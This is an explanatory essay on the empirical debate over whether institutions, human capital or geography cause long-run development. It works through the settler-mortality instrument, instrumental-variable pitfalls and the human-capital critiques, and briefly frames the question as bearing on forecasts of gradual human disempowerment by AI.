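# Do institutions cause development? The empirical disputes and their bearing on forecasts of AI-driven disempowerment

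## What it means to call institutions the fundamental cause, and how the claim is tested

Output per head in the 12 richest countries averages about 63 times that in the 11 poorest, even after adjusting for price differences, according to Daron Acemoglu's *Nobel Lecture* (2025). Acemoglu shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with Simon Johnson and James Robinson for work on one explanation for this gap. They argue that rich countries are rich because their institutions, the rules that govern economic and political life, give most people a reason to invest and invent. In poor countries, they argue, the rules mostly serve a small group, which uses the wealth it gains to keep those rules in place.

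Whether this is right matters for forecasts of AI's political effects. Some forecasters predict gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces them in each. That prediction relies on the same idea that whoever holds economic power goes on to shape the rules.

### Institutions and fundamental causes

The usual definition comes from the economic historian Douglass North, who called institutions "the rules of the game in a society". These rules can be formal, such as statutes and constitutions, or informal, such as social norms. An institution also includes how officials enforce the law. Economic institutions include property rights and contract law, while political institutions determine who holds power and what limits it.

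A country with more machines, better-trained workers and newer technology will produce more, but this does not explain why it has more of these things than its neighbours. Economists call capital, skills and technology proximate causes of income, and they call whatever explains why countries differ in them the fundamental cause. Nunn and Valencia Caicedo (2024) recall that as late as the 1990s, the dominant view was that saving and investment were the key to growth. North and Robert Thomas had already objected in 1973 that innovation, education and the accumulation of capital "are not causes of growth; they are growth". Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2004) build on that objection in *Institutions as the Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth*. They set luck aside, compare institutions, geography and culture, and conclude that institutions are the fundamental cause.

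Institutions can be the fundamental cause of development and still have causes of their own, since societies, or powerful groups within them, choose the rules. The same rules can also have different effects in different circumstances. Laws that protect only a small elite's property may do little harm while that elite holds all the good investment opportunities, but a great deal once other people have them. Cantoni and Yuchtman, in *Acemoglu, Johnson, and Robinson*, go further and treat such historically contingent effects as central to the laureates' work. On that reading, an effect that economists measure in one era need not hold in the next.

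Whether education is a proximate cause is also disputed. The critics who put human capital first argue that schooling changes how people govern themselves, which would make it a deeper cause.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2019), in *Rents and Economic Development*, sort institutions into two types. Inclusive economic institutions create incentives and opportunities for a broad cross-section of society, and extractive ones do not. For example, when Mexico's government privatised its telephone company in 1990, it passed the monopoly intact to the businessman Carlos Slim. The OECD later put the cost of monopoly power to Mexico at 1.8 percent of GDP a year. Political institutions count as inclusive only if power is widely spread and the state is strong enough to enforce its rules. Somalia counts as extractive because it has hardly any state, even though adult men in its clans decide matters together.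 China also counts as extractive because power is concentrated, even though its state is strong. A single score is unlikely to capture all of such a broad category.

These definitions deliberately leave out growth. If "good institutions" meant whichever institutions produce growth, the claim that good institutions cause growth would be true by definition. The definitions also depend on whose property is secure. English planters in colonial Barbados had quite secure ownership of their plantations and the people they enslaved, yet Acemoglu treats Barbados as a leading example of extraction.

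### The vicious circle, link by link

Acemoglu and Robinson call the mechanisms that sustain extractive institutions a "vicious circle". In their account, the institutions enrich a narrow group, which uses its wealth to gain political power and then uses that power to keep the institutions in place. This explanation makes four separate claims.

1. Institutions affect prosperity. The rules influence how much a country produces, and also who gets it.
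2. Economic power brings political power. A rich group can sway legislators, organise its supporters or hire force. Acemoglu and colleagues call this de facto power, as opposed to the de jure power that a constitution assigns.
3. Political power sets institutions. When groups want different rules, the stronger one usually gets its way, even if other rules would make the country richer.
4. The arrangement persists. Those who gain from today's rules have the money and the offices with which to defend them tomorrow.

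Link 3 needs explaining, because a ruler could in principle adopt the rules that make the country richest and then take a large share of the proceeds. Acemoglu and colleagues answer that nobody could trust the ruler to keep this bargain. A medieval king could promise to respect his subjects' property, but he could also break the promise, and lenders knew this because kings had often defaulted on their debts. To make the promise credible, he would have had to give up power, and with it his income from seizures and privileges. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They have helped us understand differences in prosperity between nations* (2024) similarly argues that countries get stuck because no one trusts rulers' promises of reform as long as those rulers are sure to stay in control.

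Evidence for one link is not evidence for the others, as seventeenth-century England shows. Atlantic trade enriched merchants and landowners, who could then field armies capable of beating the king (link 2). They used their victories to strip the crown of much of its power and strengthen their own property rights (link 3). This ended the old arrangement, so link 4 failed because links 2 and 3 held. Acemoglu and Robinson accept such cases and expect large shocks to break the circle occasionally. Acemoglu also separates persistence, in which institutions keep their form, from path dependence, in which they change but their starting point influences how. A finding of path dependence therefore supports link 4 less strongly than it may seem to.

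Link 1 covers both the size of a country's income and its division. Most of the famous tests concern size, including the one that uses settler mortality, the death rates of Europeans in the colonies. The circle, however, depends on division. If rules moved money to a narrow group without changing average income, that group would still have more to spend on political influence. Refuting the evidence on national income would therefore badly damage the theory of development but do less damage to the theory of entrenchment.

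A forecast that depends on the whole circle, however, requires all four links to hold. If each link independently had an 80 percent chance of holding in a new setting, the chance that all four would hold is about 41 percent.

### Why the correlation proves little

Nobody disputes that rich countries tend to have better institutions. Political Risk Services, a private company, rates countries' expropriation risk from 0 to 10, where 10 means investment is safest from seizure. Countries with higher average scores between 1985 and 1995 also had higher incomes in 1995. Recent data show a similar pattern. In a simple regression, the World Bank's Rule of Law index accounts for 56 percent of the variation in the logarithm of income per head.

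This pattern could have other explanations. Causation could run from income to institutions, because courts, police and land registries cost money and only rich countries can afford good ones. Some omitted cause could also drive both. Montesquieu thought that hot climates made people both unproductive and unfit for self-government. His theory is condescending and probably wrong, but if anything like it were true, institutions and income would move together without either affecting the other.

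Random error in the institutional scores also pulls the estimated effect of institutions towards zero. Analysts who know that a country is thriving may rate its rules generously, which pushes the estimate up. Because these errors work in opposite directions, researchers cannot correct for them simply by reducing the correlation by a safe margin.

### Instrumental variables and fixed effects

One way out is to find something that changed institutions for reasons unrelated to income. Economists call it an instrumental variable, or instrument.

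Suppose, to invent a case, that an empire once gave each of its 100 colonies one of two legal charters by drawing lots. Today the colonies that drew the first charter average 7 on the expropriation risk score, and the rest average 5. Income per head averages $12,000 in the first group and $8,000 in the second. The lottery could not have responded to climate or to later wealth, so (chance aside) the $4,000 gap must go back to the charters. If the charters affect income only by making property safer, then 2 points of safety produced $4,000, and the effect is

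$4,000 ÷ 2 points = $2,000 per point.

In general, the effect of institutions on income equals the instrument's effect on income divided by its effect on institutions. Angrist and Kolesár (2021), in *One Instrument to Rule Them All*, write this as β = δ/π, where δ is the instrument's effect on the outcome and π is its effect on the suspected cause. The regression that estimates π is called the first stage. A plain comparison of the 100 colonies might have given $3,000 per point, with the extra $1,000 arising because rich colonies can pay for good courts.

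An instrument must shift institutions, and it must have no connection with income except through them. The lottery satisfies part of the second condition, because chance alone decided which colony got which charter. It does not guarantee the other part, the exclusion restriction, which is the assumption that the charter affects income only through institutions. Suppose the first charter also obliged governors to build schools, and the schools alone added $1,500 to income. Institutions then account for only $2,500 of the gap, so the true effect is $1,250 per point and the estimate of $2,000 is 60 percent too high.

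Researchers can check the first condition by looking at the first stage. They have to defend the exclusion restriction mostly by argument, although the data can sometimes expose a violation. *Instrumental Variables* (2014), a survey of the method, calls this restriction the most critical and typically the most controversial assumption. The survey discusses letters to doctors as an instrument for flu vaccination. If a letter also prompts a doctor to take other precautions, it affects patients' health by a second route, which violates the restriction even if the letters were sent at random.

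A weak instrument, one that barely shifts the suspected cause, makes every other flaw worse. If the two groups of colonies differed by 0.2 points instead of 2, the same $1,500 from the schools, divided by 0.2, would add $7,500 to the estimated effect of each point. Small errors would matter even without the schools. If each point truly added $2,000 to income, the income gap would be $400, and if chance made the gap in scores look like 0.1 or 0.3, the estimate would be $4,000 or about $1,330. Lal, Lockhart and colleagues (2023), in *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science*, describe this as a "divide-by-zero" problem. A common rule of thumb is that the first-stage F-statistic, which measures how clearly the instrument predicts the cause, should be above 10.

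Lal and colleagues reran 70 instrumental-variable designs from 67 articles in three leading political science journals and found that at least 11 percent relied on weak instruments. In 68 of the 70, the instrumental estimate was larger than the ordinary regression estimate, and in 24 it was at least five times larger. This is odd because researchers usually use an instrument when they fear the ordinary estimate is too high. For instruments drawn from history or nature, the gap grew as the instrument weakened, but it hardly did for those from experiments. Correcting for measurement error could explain part of the gap, but the pattern is what one would expect if many of these instruments also affected the outcome through something other than the supposed cause.

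Angrist and Kolesár worry less about weak instruments. They show that with a single instrument, the margin of error widens as the instrument weakens, so a weak instrument tends to give an imprecise estimate and seldom a precise but wrong one. Their conclusion assumes the exclusion restriction, however, and they support it with three studies of schooling, family size and class size, none of which compares countries. They also note that when effects differ from case to case, the ratio gives a weighted average of them. In the invented example, the colonies whose property protection the charter changed most would get the most weight.

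Another approach, country fixed effects, compares each country with itself over time. The United States is richer and more democratic than Colombia for many historical reasons. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Income and Democracy*, instead ask whether Colombia becomes relatively more democratic as it becomes relatively richer. This comparison removes the influence of everything about Colombia that stays constant, but not of causes that change over time, and it can make measurement error worse. The method also discards all the differences between countries, as Mummolo and Peterson (2018) stress in *Improving the Interpretation of Fixed Effects Regression Results*. A country whose institutions did not change during the period contributes nothing to an estimate of their effect, which is a problem when the theory concerns institutions that persist.

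### The four positions

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson argue that institutions are the fundamental cause of development because the rules determine whether people invest, learn and innovate, and so whether a country grows rich. Edward Glaeser, Rafael La Porta, Florencio López de Silanes and Andrei Shleifer put human capital first, partly because, according to Truth on the Market's *And the 2024 Economics Nobel Goes to…* (2024), scores for institutions fluctuate while levels of education remain stable. Jeffrey Sachs and others put geography first, arguing that tropical soils, climate and diseases such as malaria hold incomes down directly, whatever a country's institutions. Others put growth first, following the political scientist Seymour Martin Lipset. His 1959 modernization hypothesis holds that countries become and remain democratic as they grow richer, more urban and better educated,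 so good political institutions are largely a result of development.

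## The case for institutions

*The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2001) makes the best-known case for institutions. It starts from the fact that European empires settled some colonies and took wealth from others, and it uses deaths from disease among European newcomers as an instrument for present-day institutions.

### From settler deaths to present-day income

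The argument begins with where Europeans were willing to live. In the Sierra Leone Company's first year, 1792–93, 72 percent of its European settlers died. The British and French press reported death rates in the colonies, so people at home knew the risks. A British committee choosing where to send convicts rejected an island in the Gambia River because it considered the death rate too high even for convicts, and Britain sent them to Australia instead.

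Where few Europeans settled, the colonisers built states mainly to extract wealth. By one estimate, France took half of the output of Dahomey (now Benin) between 1905 and 1914. Where many settled, they demanded the rights they had known at home. Australia's early settlers, most of them former convicts, wanted jury trials and elected representatives, and Britain eventually granted both. Settlers also influenced policy within Africa. British officials held down the price of cocoa in Ghana, which had no comparable group of European farmers, but supported the price of cereals in Kenya, where European settlers grew them.

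In his Nobel lecture, Acemoglu adds that colonisers also tried to set up extractive regimes in Australia and the future United States. They failed because settlers could move away to open land, and because the authorities were less willing to treat Europeans as harshly as they treated native people. The better institutions were for Europeans only. Johnson says in his own Nobel lecture that Indigenous people in settler colonies typically fared no better than those under extractive rule.

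These arrangements outlasted the empires. Guatemala kept forced labour until 1945, more than a century after independence, and Mobutu brought it back in Zaire. Acemoglu and colleagues offer three reasons. Courts and checks on government are expensive to build, so a new elite that inherits an extractive state may prefer to keep using it. A small elite has more to gain from extraction, because each member gets a larger share. And people who have invested under secure property rights will defend those rights, but an extractive state has few such people.

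The last step is that insecure property discourages investment and so keeps incomes low today. Settler deaths can be used to measure this effect only if the diseases that caused them do not lower present incomes in some other way. Malaria and yellow fever caused about 80 percent of European deaths in the tropics, but adults who had grown up with these diseases had usually acquired some immunity. Local troops serving with the British army in Bengal and Madras died at yearly rates of 11 and 13 per thousand, slightly below the rate for British troops in Britain. British troops there died at rates of 70 to 170 per thousand. But malaria still killed many local children, and Sachs and others argue that it holds back incomes directly.

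### How the authors built the mortality series

Most of the figures come from the historian Philip Curtin, who collected army medical records. Armies began keeping these systematically only after 1815. The standard measure is deaths per year in a force kept at 1,000 men, with a new arrival replacing each man who dies. The rate can therefore exceed 1,000. It is 2,940 for Mali and 8.55 for New Zealand.

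Acemoglu and colleagues took the earliest death rate available for each country, since later ones reflect better medicine. For much of Latin America they used Vatican data on the deaths of bishops between 1604 and 1876, because the Spanish and Portuguese armies kept poor records. They rescaled these rates because bishops lived more comfortably than soldiers, using Mexico, which appears in both sets of data, as the benchmark. They also gave some countries the death rate of a neighbour with similar diseases. Critics dispute several of these choices.

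"The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development" uses data on settler mortality, expropriation risk and income for 64 former colonies. Typical income per head in 1995 was about $7,300 in the quarter of colonies with the lowest mortality and about $1,300 in the quarter with the highest.

### What the three main numbers mean

The regressions use the logarithm of income, so each extra point on the expropriation risk score goes with income higher by a fixed factor. An ordinary regression across the 64 countries gives a slope of 0.52, which means that one extra point of safety is correlated with, but not shown to cause, an income about 1.7 times as high (e^0.52 ≈ 1.68).

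The first stage relates the score to the logarithm of settler mortality. Using the logarithm keeps the extreme African death rates from dominating the result. The slope is −0.61, so doubling the death rate is associated with a score about 0.4 points lower. Mortality alone accounts for 27 percent of the variation in the scores, and the implied F-statistic is about 22, above the usual threshold of 10.

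The instrumented estimate is 0.94. If the method is sound, one extra point of safety makes income about 2.6 times as high. The standard error is 0.16, so allowing for chance, the multiple could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.9 to 3.5.

Johnson reports that the logarithm of 1995 income falls by 0.57 for each unit increase in the logarithm of mortality. Dividing −0.57 by −0.61, as described earlier, gives 0.93, which matches the published estimate apart from rounding. The instrumented slope is much steeper than the ordinary one, a puzzling gap that the authors attribute mainly to errors in measuring institutions.

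Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the size of the effect with Nigeria, which scores 5.6 for safety from expropriation, and Chile, which scores 2.2 points higher at 7.8. With the ordinary slope, this difference goes with an income about 3 times as high in Chile (2.2 × 0.52 = 1.14, and e^1.14 ≈ 3.1). With the instrumented slope, it makes Chile almost 8 times as rich (2.2 × 0.94 = 2.07, and e^2.07 ≈ 7.9). Acemoglu and colleagues call this a 7-fold difference because they count only the gain. Chile was about 12.5 times as rich as Nigeria in 1995, so institutions would explain most of the income gap and leave a factor of about 1.6 to other causes. Acemoglu and colleagues treat their figure as an upper bound, since part of the difference between the two scores may be error.

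They also reran the estimate on different groups of countries and with different controls.

| Sample or method | Slope (standard error) | Each extra point multiplies income by |
|---|---|---|
| All 64 former colonies | 0.94 (0.16) | 2.6 |
| Without the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand | 1.28 (0.36) | 3.6 |
| Without African countries | 0.58 (0.10) | 1.8 |
| 25 former British colonies only | 1.07 (0.24) | 2.9 |
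| Holding malaria in 1994 constant | 0.69 (0.25) | 2.0 |
| Past yellow fever as the instrument | 0.91 (0.24) | 2.5 |

The effect remains in all these checks, but its size varies a good deal, and it is not statistically significant within Africa alone. "The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development" also uses the European share of the population in 1900 as the instrument, which gives an estimate of 0.87. With that instrument, settler mortality has no detectable effect of its own on income. This result is limited support, because settlers could have raised incomes by other means, such as schooling, which would make both instruments invalid for the same reason. The paper includes a caution about tests of this kind.

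### Are Africa and the tropics poorer for other reasons?

The most striking claim in the 2001 paper is that, once institutions are held constant, countries in Africa or near the equator do not have lower incomes. In the ordinary regression, African countries are about 59 percent poorer than countries in the Americas with the same institutional score and latitude. In the instrumented regression, the gap is about 37 percent and statistically insignificant. The effect of distance from the equator is also insignificant, and the estimate is negative, the opposite of what we would expect if being in the tropics made countries poor.

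The difference is not statistically significant, but it could still be large. The data are compatible with African countries being anywhere from about 69 percent poorer to 28 percent richer than predicted from their institutions. The result also depends on the steeper slope, because Africa's low scores explain more of its poverty when each point on the score accounts for more income. If the slope is exaggerated, the share of poverty explained by institutions is too.

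Newer versions of the same regression do not support the claim about Africa. Johnson used a different mortality series and measured institutions by averaging ratings for corruption, law and order, and the quality of the bureaucracy. With institutions held constant, African countries were about 70 percent poorer than those in the Americas in 1995 and about 58 percent poorer in 2023, and both gaps are very unlikely to be due to chance. Institutions still had a large effect in these regressions, which supports the main claim, but something else about Africa seems to matter as well. The claim about the tropics holds up better, since none of Johnson's regressions shows a significant penalty for being near the equator.

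### Which institutions matter

The expropriation risk score stands in for a "cluster of institutions". Acemoglu and Johnson (2003) tried to separate two parts of this cluster in *Unbundling Institutions*. Property rights institutions protect people from the government and powerful elites. Contracting institutions help private parties enforce agreements, and they vary widely across countries. Enforcing a simple commercial debt took about 495 days in the Dominican Republic and 50 in New Zealand.

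Acemoglu and Johnson needed a separate instrument for each suspected cause. For property rights, they again used settler mortality. For contract enforcement, they used the colony's legal system, since Britain imposed common law and the other powers mostly imposed French-style civil law, which requires more formal steps to collect a debt. As the method requires, each instrument predicted only one of the two institutions. Settler mortality predicted limits on rulers, and the legal system predicted legal formality.

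Acemoglu and Johnson measured property rights mainly by how tightly a country constrains its executive, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each extra point multiplied income by about 2.7. After controlling for property rights, they found no detectable negative effect of slow, formal courts on income, although such courts seemed to hold back stock markets. They suggest that people can work around bad courts. For example, a lender who doubts that a court will help can charge more interest or lend only to borrowers with good reputations. But no contract can stop the state from seizing property, because the state enforces contracts.

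This result matters for the vicious circle because it identifies the rules that restrain the powerful as the ones that raise income. However, it does not independently confirm the 2001 study, because it relies on the same mortality figures. When the authors replaced these figures with population density in 1500, the estimate was similar (0.88 instead of 0.99). They argue that dense populations gave colonisers people to exploit, an idea they also use in their work on the reversal of fortune among colonies.

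The size of the effect also raises doubts. A one-standard-deviation improvement in constraints raises log income by 1.9 standard deviations. Taken literally, this means that differences in constraints alone would make incomes vary almost twice as much as they do. That could be true only if much of the variation in the scores is noise or other causes push incomes the opposite way.

### Institutions, geography and trade compared

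Rodrik, Subramanian and Trebbi (2004) reached a similar conclusion in *Institutions Rule*. They estimated the separate effects of institutions, geography and trade on income, using instruments for institutions and trade, and concluded that the quality of institutions "trumps" everything else. Geography had at best a weak direct effect on income but a strong indirect one, because it influenced which institutions a country had. In their 2002 working paper, the estimated effect of trade was almost always statistically insignificant once institutions were held constant, and it was often negative.

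According to an article on these findings for the IMF (2003), the difference in institutional quality between Bolivia and South Korea corresponds to a 6.4-fold difference in income. The article also reports that trade and good institutions encourage each other, so trade could still raise incomes indirectly. The agreement with the 2001 study is weaker evidence than it seems, because Rodrik and his co-authors also used settler mortality as an instrument for institutions.

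### The division of Korea

Korea offers evidence that does not depend on settler mortality. When Japanese rule ended in 1945, the North and the South had similar incomes and shared a language, culture and long history. The North then adopted central planning, while the South kept private property and markets. According to Johnson, South Korea's income per head rose from under 10 percent of the American level in 1960 to over 70 percent today, while North Korea's has not risen in decades. Climate and inherited culture cannot easily explain a gap that opened so quickly between two halves of one country.

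Glaeser, La Porta and their co-authors, who see human capital as a more basic cause of growth than institutions, reply that South Korea began growing fast under a dictator. Park Chung-hee seized power in 1961 and ruled until his assassination in 1979. Johnson himself dates the country's robust democracy only from the 1980s, after two decades of fast growth. On this view, South Korea shows that a ruler can choose good policies without any institution forcing him to, and that constraints on government may come after growth.

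The reply is sound, but it affects only part of the case. Both Koreas were dictatorships in the 1960s and 1970s, so dictatorship cannot explain the difference between them. The most obvious candidate is that the South allowed private enterprise and the North suppressed it, which supports the claim that economic institutions matter. But the comparison counts against the stronger claim that a country must limit its rulers before people will invest, and Acemoglu and Johnson chose limits on rulers as their main measure of property rights. Acemoglu and colleagues had cited South Korea in the 1960s as an example of the gains from better institutions, so they cannot have meant only democratic ones. Korea is also a single comparison, and the two states differed in their allies and their access to foreign markets as well as in their institutions.

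### The Nobel lectures and the four links

The prize committee honoured the work on colonial institutions together with Acemoglu and Robinson's research on how democracies emerge. Acemoglu and Johnson lectured in Stockholm in December 2024, published revised versions of their lectures in 2025, and stand by the 2001 result. Johnson replaced the disputed mortality figures with a series that draws on British life insurance records and caps deaths at 250 per thousand. On the three-part measure of institutions, the instrumented slope is 1.07 for incomes in 1995 and 1.03 for incomes in 2023. Johnson concludes that differences in institutions can explain 50 to 70 percent of the variation in income among the former colonies.

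Acemoglu uses the World Bank's Rule of Law index instead and arrives at a similar share, perhaps as much as 51 percent. He warns that this is not the share due to colonial history. Settler mortality accounts for about 41 percent of the variation in the former colonies' present institutions, and the rest has not been traced to colonial origins. He also connects institutions to technology, finding that former colonies with a weaker rule of law use capital and labour less efficiently and export fewer advanced products.

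Nearly all of this statistical evidence concerns link 1, and within it the size of national income, not its division.

The first stage gives some support to link 4, persistence, since colonial death rates could hardly predict today's institutions if nothing had carried over. The direct evidence is modest. In the 2001 study, constraints on the executive in 1900 accounted for 20 percent of the variation in expropriation risk scores about 90 years later. Johnson now thinks it "too strong" to say that early institutions have persisted, because many details have changed, and prefers to speak of path dependence. He also argues that strong institutions last only as long as they deliver shared prosperity, and that rapid automation can undermine even the strongest democracy.

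The mortality regressions cannot test links 2 and 3 because they include no measure of an elite's wealth or its influence over the rules. Support for these links comes from historical cases, such as the cereal farmers of Kenya, and from theory. Acemoglu says that, according to the theory, a powerful group can lock in its advantage but will not inevitably do so.

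## The case for human capital

Europeans who settled in a colony brought their education and skills as well as their expectations about juries and elected assemblies. Glaeser, La Porta and colleagues (2004), in *Do Institutions Cause Growth?*, argue that these skills matter more for growth than limits on government do.

Glaeser and colleagues agree with Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson that people invest only when their property is reasonably safe, but disagree about what makes it safe in a poor country. On the institutional view, property is safe when institutions stop rulers from taking it. Glaeser and colleagues think that most rulers of poor countries could take it, and that some choose not to. They argue that under those rulers, as in South Korea, people accumulate skills and capital, and better political institutions follow.

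### What the institutional scores record

Glaeser and colleagues start with how institutions are measured. Following North, they define institutions as lasting constraints. A dictator's good policy does not qualify, because he can reverse it whenever he likes.

The expropriation risk score does badly by this standard. In 1984 the ten countries with the safest scores included Singapore and the Soviet Union. Between 1982 and 1997 Iran's score rose from 1 to 9, and those of Libya and Syria rose from 1.5 to 9, although their rulers faced no significant new limits. The analysts seem to have rated governments' recent behavior.

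Polity IV, a database that political scientists compile, scores constraints on the executive from 1 to 7. The score is meant to measure limits on rulers, and Glaeser and colleagues consider it the best of the usual measures, but it mostly reflects the latest election. Haiti scored 1 under dictatorship, 6 when Jean-Bertrand Aristide won the presidency in 1990, 1 after his overthrow, 6 or 7 after his return, and 3 by 2000. China scored 3 under Mao and Chile scored 1 under Pinochet, though it is hard to believe that property was safer in Mao's China.

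Schooling is much steadier over time than constraints on the executive. Across 50 countries, adults' average years of schooling in 1960 account for 73 percent of the variation in 2000, while the figure for constraints on the executive is only 9 percent. Glaeser and colleagues conclude that human capital is the "deeper" of the two.

That comparison overstates how persistent schooling is. The measure covers everyone over 25, so a person aged 30 in 1960 could still count in 2000. Even if a government closed every school, the average would barely change for years. The 9 percent is more informative because it means formal limits on rulers did not persist well over those four decades, which is a problem for link 4.

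Glaeser and colleagues also looked at written rules, such as how long supreme court judges serve and whether courts can strike down laws. These two measures are barely correlated with income per head (0.03 and −0.06), while the expropriation score has a correlation of 0.79. They suspect that the usual scores go with income because rich countries behave better, whatever their constitutions require. However, institutions include enforcement, so a judge's formal tenure is a poor measure of them too. The written rules are also somewhat related to the scores, since judicial independence has a correlation of 0.35 with constraints on the executive.

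As with Korea, this criticism counts more against the claim that countries need limits on rulers to grow than against the broader claim that secure property matters. Settler mortality predicts the scores, so they seem to reflect something lasting, though that could be schooling.

### Schooling, limits on rulers and later growth

A country's average institutional score between 1960 and 2000 correlates with its growth over the same years. But the average includes scores from after the country had grown, so growth may have raised the scores. Glaeser and colleagues therefore used scores from the start of each period.

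In a regression covering 57 countries from 1960 to 2000, with initial income and climate held constant, countries with twice as much initial schooling grew about 0.67 percentage points a year faster, enough to make them 30 percent richer after 40 years. An extra point on the scale of initial constraints on the executive was associated with only 0.08 percentage points more annual growth, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In separate regressions for each decade, schooling always predicted growth, though weakly in the 1990s, while constraints predicted it only in the 1980s.

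Older data give a similar result in a sample of 16 countries, where primary school enrolment in 1870 predicted growth up to 1950 and constraints on the executive did not. In a sample of 27 countries, starting from enrolment in 1900, neither predicted growth.

The result for constraints is weaker than it looks. Allowing for chance, each point could have added as much as 0.24 percentage points a year to growth, so moving from 1 to 7 could have added about 1.4, a very large effect. The first argument also undermines this one, because if the score changes sharply with each election, a single year's value is a noisy measure of a country's lasting constraints and would predict growth poorly even if those constraints mattered a great deal. Acemoglu, Gallego and Robinson (2014) point out in *Institutions, Human Capital and Development* that institutions and schooling tend to go together, so when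 a regression includes both, the one measured with less error picks up some of the other's effect.

They also object to including schooling at all. If good institutions make a country richer partly by getting its children into school, holding schooling constant hides part of their effect. This is a fair warning, but it assumes that institutions come first, which is the point in dispute.

Glaeser and colleagues also make an argument that relies less on regressions. In 1960, adults in 42 of the countries in their sample averaged less than 2.7 years of schooling. None of these countries was a stable democracy over the next four decades, and 28 were dictatorships for all or nearly all of that time. Some of the 42 escaped poverty and others did not, but since hardly any had firm limits on their rulers, such limits cannot explain much of the difference. China grew far faster under Deng Xiaoping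 than under Mao, though it had no more limits on its rulers.

Dictatorships grew more slowly on average, at about 1.4 percent a year against 2.4 percent for stable democracies. Among countries with middling schooling, dictatorships grew slightly faster (2.7 percent against 2.3), although the figure for democracies rests on only nine observations. This is decent evidence that a poor country can start growing without constraining its government, but not that the growth is secure, since the next ruler may be as destructive as Mao.

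### What the settlers brought

The third argument is that settler mortality may not be a valid instrument for institutions. If the skills that settlers "brought with them" raised incomes, then settler mortality affects income through skills as well as institutions, which violates the exclusion restriction.

The correlations fit this suspicion. Settler mortality has a correlation of −0.73 with schooling in 2000, compared with −0.54 with constraints on the executive and −0.51 with the expropriation score. Glaeser and colleagues then tried to separate the effects of schooling and institutions. This requires a second instrument, and they chose French legal origin, meaning that a country's commercial law descends from the French code. In their estimate for 47 countries, an extra year of schooling multiplies income by about 2.2, and constraints on the executive have no significant effect. When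 population density in 1500 replaces settler mortality as an instrument, the multiple is about 1.6.

Neither side should rely much on these figures. It is hard to see how one more year of school could double a country's income. The instruments' predicted values for schooling and constraints are also so closely correlated (0.82) that the regression can barely separate their effects. And French law was not always imposed from outside. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that Mexico adopted its French-inspired code in 1870, after driving the French out. Glaeser and colleagues themselves say they do not want to push the results too far. They conclude more firmly that settler mortality cannot be used to identify which of the things settlers brought affected development.

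Acemoglu and colleagues reply that the conquistadors in South America were more literate than many of the early settlers of North America. About 77 percent of the conquistadors who went to Peru with Francisco Pizarro could sign their names, the usual test of literacy for the period, as could 79 percent of those on five expeditions to what is now Colombia. In a sample of 631 indentured labourers bound for British America in 1683–84, only 41 percent could sign. Such labourers made up about 80 percent of the Europeans who went to Virginia in the seventeenth century. North America later became far better educated than South America, which Acemoglu and colleagues attribute to institutions that supported mass schooling.

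This shows that North America's first settlers were not better educated than South America's. But a colony's human capital also depends on how many of its inhabitants were settlers. Suppose that 77 percent of the colonists in one colony can write, but colonists make up only 2 percent of the population. In a second colony, 41 percent of the colonists can write, and they make up 80 percent of the population. Literate colonists are then fewer than 2 of every 100 inhabitants in the first colony and about 33 of every 100 in the second. The conquistadors could therefore have been better educated than the Virginians and still have added much less to the average education of their colonies.

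So the size of the European share of the colonial population matters. Easterly and Levine (2016), in *The European Origins of Economic Development*, collected figures for it from colonial records going back to the sixteenth century. Each additional 10 percentage points is associated with an income about 43 percent higher today. The colonial share predicts income better than the share of people with European ancestry now, which suggests that the effect comes from something the settlers started.

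The surprising part is what happens in colonies where Europeans were few. One might expect these to be the extractive ones, where more Europeans meant more extraction. Among colonies less than 12.5 percent European, however, the relationship is more than twice as steep as in the full sample. Easterly and Levine conclude that skills, technology and other things that Europeans brought outweighed the harm done by extractive institutions once the European share passed 4.8 percent. Below that level, their estimates imply that a country ended up poorer than if it had had no European settlers, as the theory of extraction would predict. (These estimates concern output today and leave out the enslavement and killing that came with settlement.)

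Easterly and Levine say that their study does not settle which channel matters. The European share stops predicting income once they hold constant either current schooling or the current quality of government. Acemoglu and colleagues, responding to an earlier draft, add that many of the population figures date from long after colonisation began. The figure for Jamaica, for example, is an average for 1700 to 1750, by which time the colony's institutions had already affected who wanted to live there.

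### Schooling in regions of the same country

One way to avoid the problems of comparing countries is to compare places under the same national government. In *Human Capital and Regional Development*, Gennaioli, La Porta and colleagues (2012) assembled data on 1,569 regions in 110 countries, which together produce 97 percent of the world's output. Three of the four authors also wrote the 2004 paper. They used country fixed effects, so they compared each region only with others in the same country. Schooling can differ enormously within a country. In Kenya, adults in Nairobi averaged 8 years of schooling, and those in the north-east averaged 0.6.

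Schooling alone accounts for 38 percent of the variation in income within countries, and each extra year is associated with about 33 percent higher income. An index of institutional quality accounts for 25 percent of the variation between countries but none of the variation within them. In earlier work on the Americas with Melissa Dell, Acemoglu himself found that education accounts for about half of the income variation within countries.

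The finding about schooling is solid as a correlation. The finding about institutions is less informative, because comparing regions within a country removes whatever those regions share, including the constitution and the limits on the president. The remaining measure of institutions is an index built largely from surveys of business managers, who reported things like bribes, power cuts and days spent with tax officials. Acemoglu and colleagues note that in a country with too little taxation, more meetings with tax officials might be a good sign. On average, the index is lower in a country's richest region than in its poorest. Gennaioli and colleagues take this as evidence that institutions explain little, and they report the same pattern in more objective ratings of business regulation. But the index's lower scores in richer regions could equally mean that it measures the wrong things.

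Educated people also move to richer places, as educated Kenyans do to Nairobi, so regions with more schooling would have higher incomes even if schooling had no effect on income. Gennaioli and colleagues expect this migration, since their model predicts that the most skilled people have the most to gain from moving, so they also examined several thousand firms. Firms whose managers had more education were more productive, which is harder to explain by migration alone, although productive firms can presumably attract educated managers too.

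### Are the returns to schooling too large?

In a simple comparison of 62 former colonies, Acemoglu and colleagues find that each extra year of average schooling is associated with income about 35 log points higher, or roughly 42 percent. Yet studies of individual workers usually find that an extra year raises wages by only 6 to 10 percent.

The two numbers should be close. If a year of school makes each worker 8 percent more productive, then a country in which everyone has an extra year should produce about 8 percent more, assuming investment keeps pace. The national effect could be larger if educated people also made their neighbours more productive, but these spillovers would have to make it several times larger, and most studies find them to be small. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the estimated national effect of schooling includes the effect of something else, most likely institutions.

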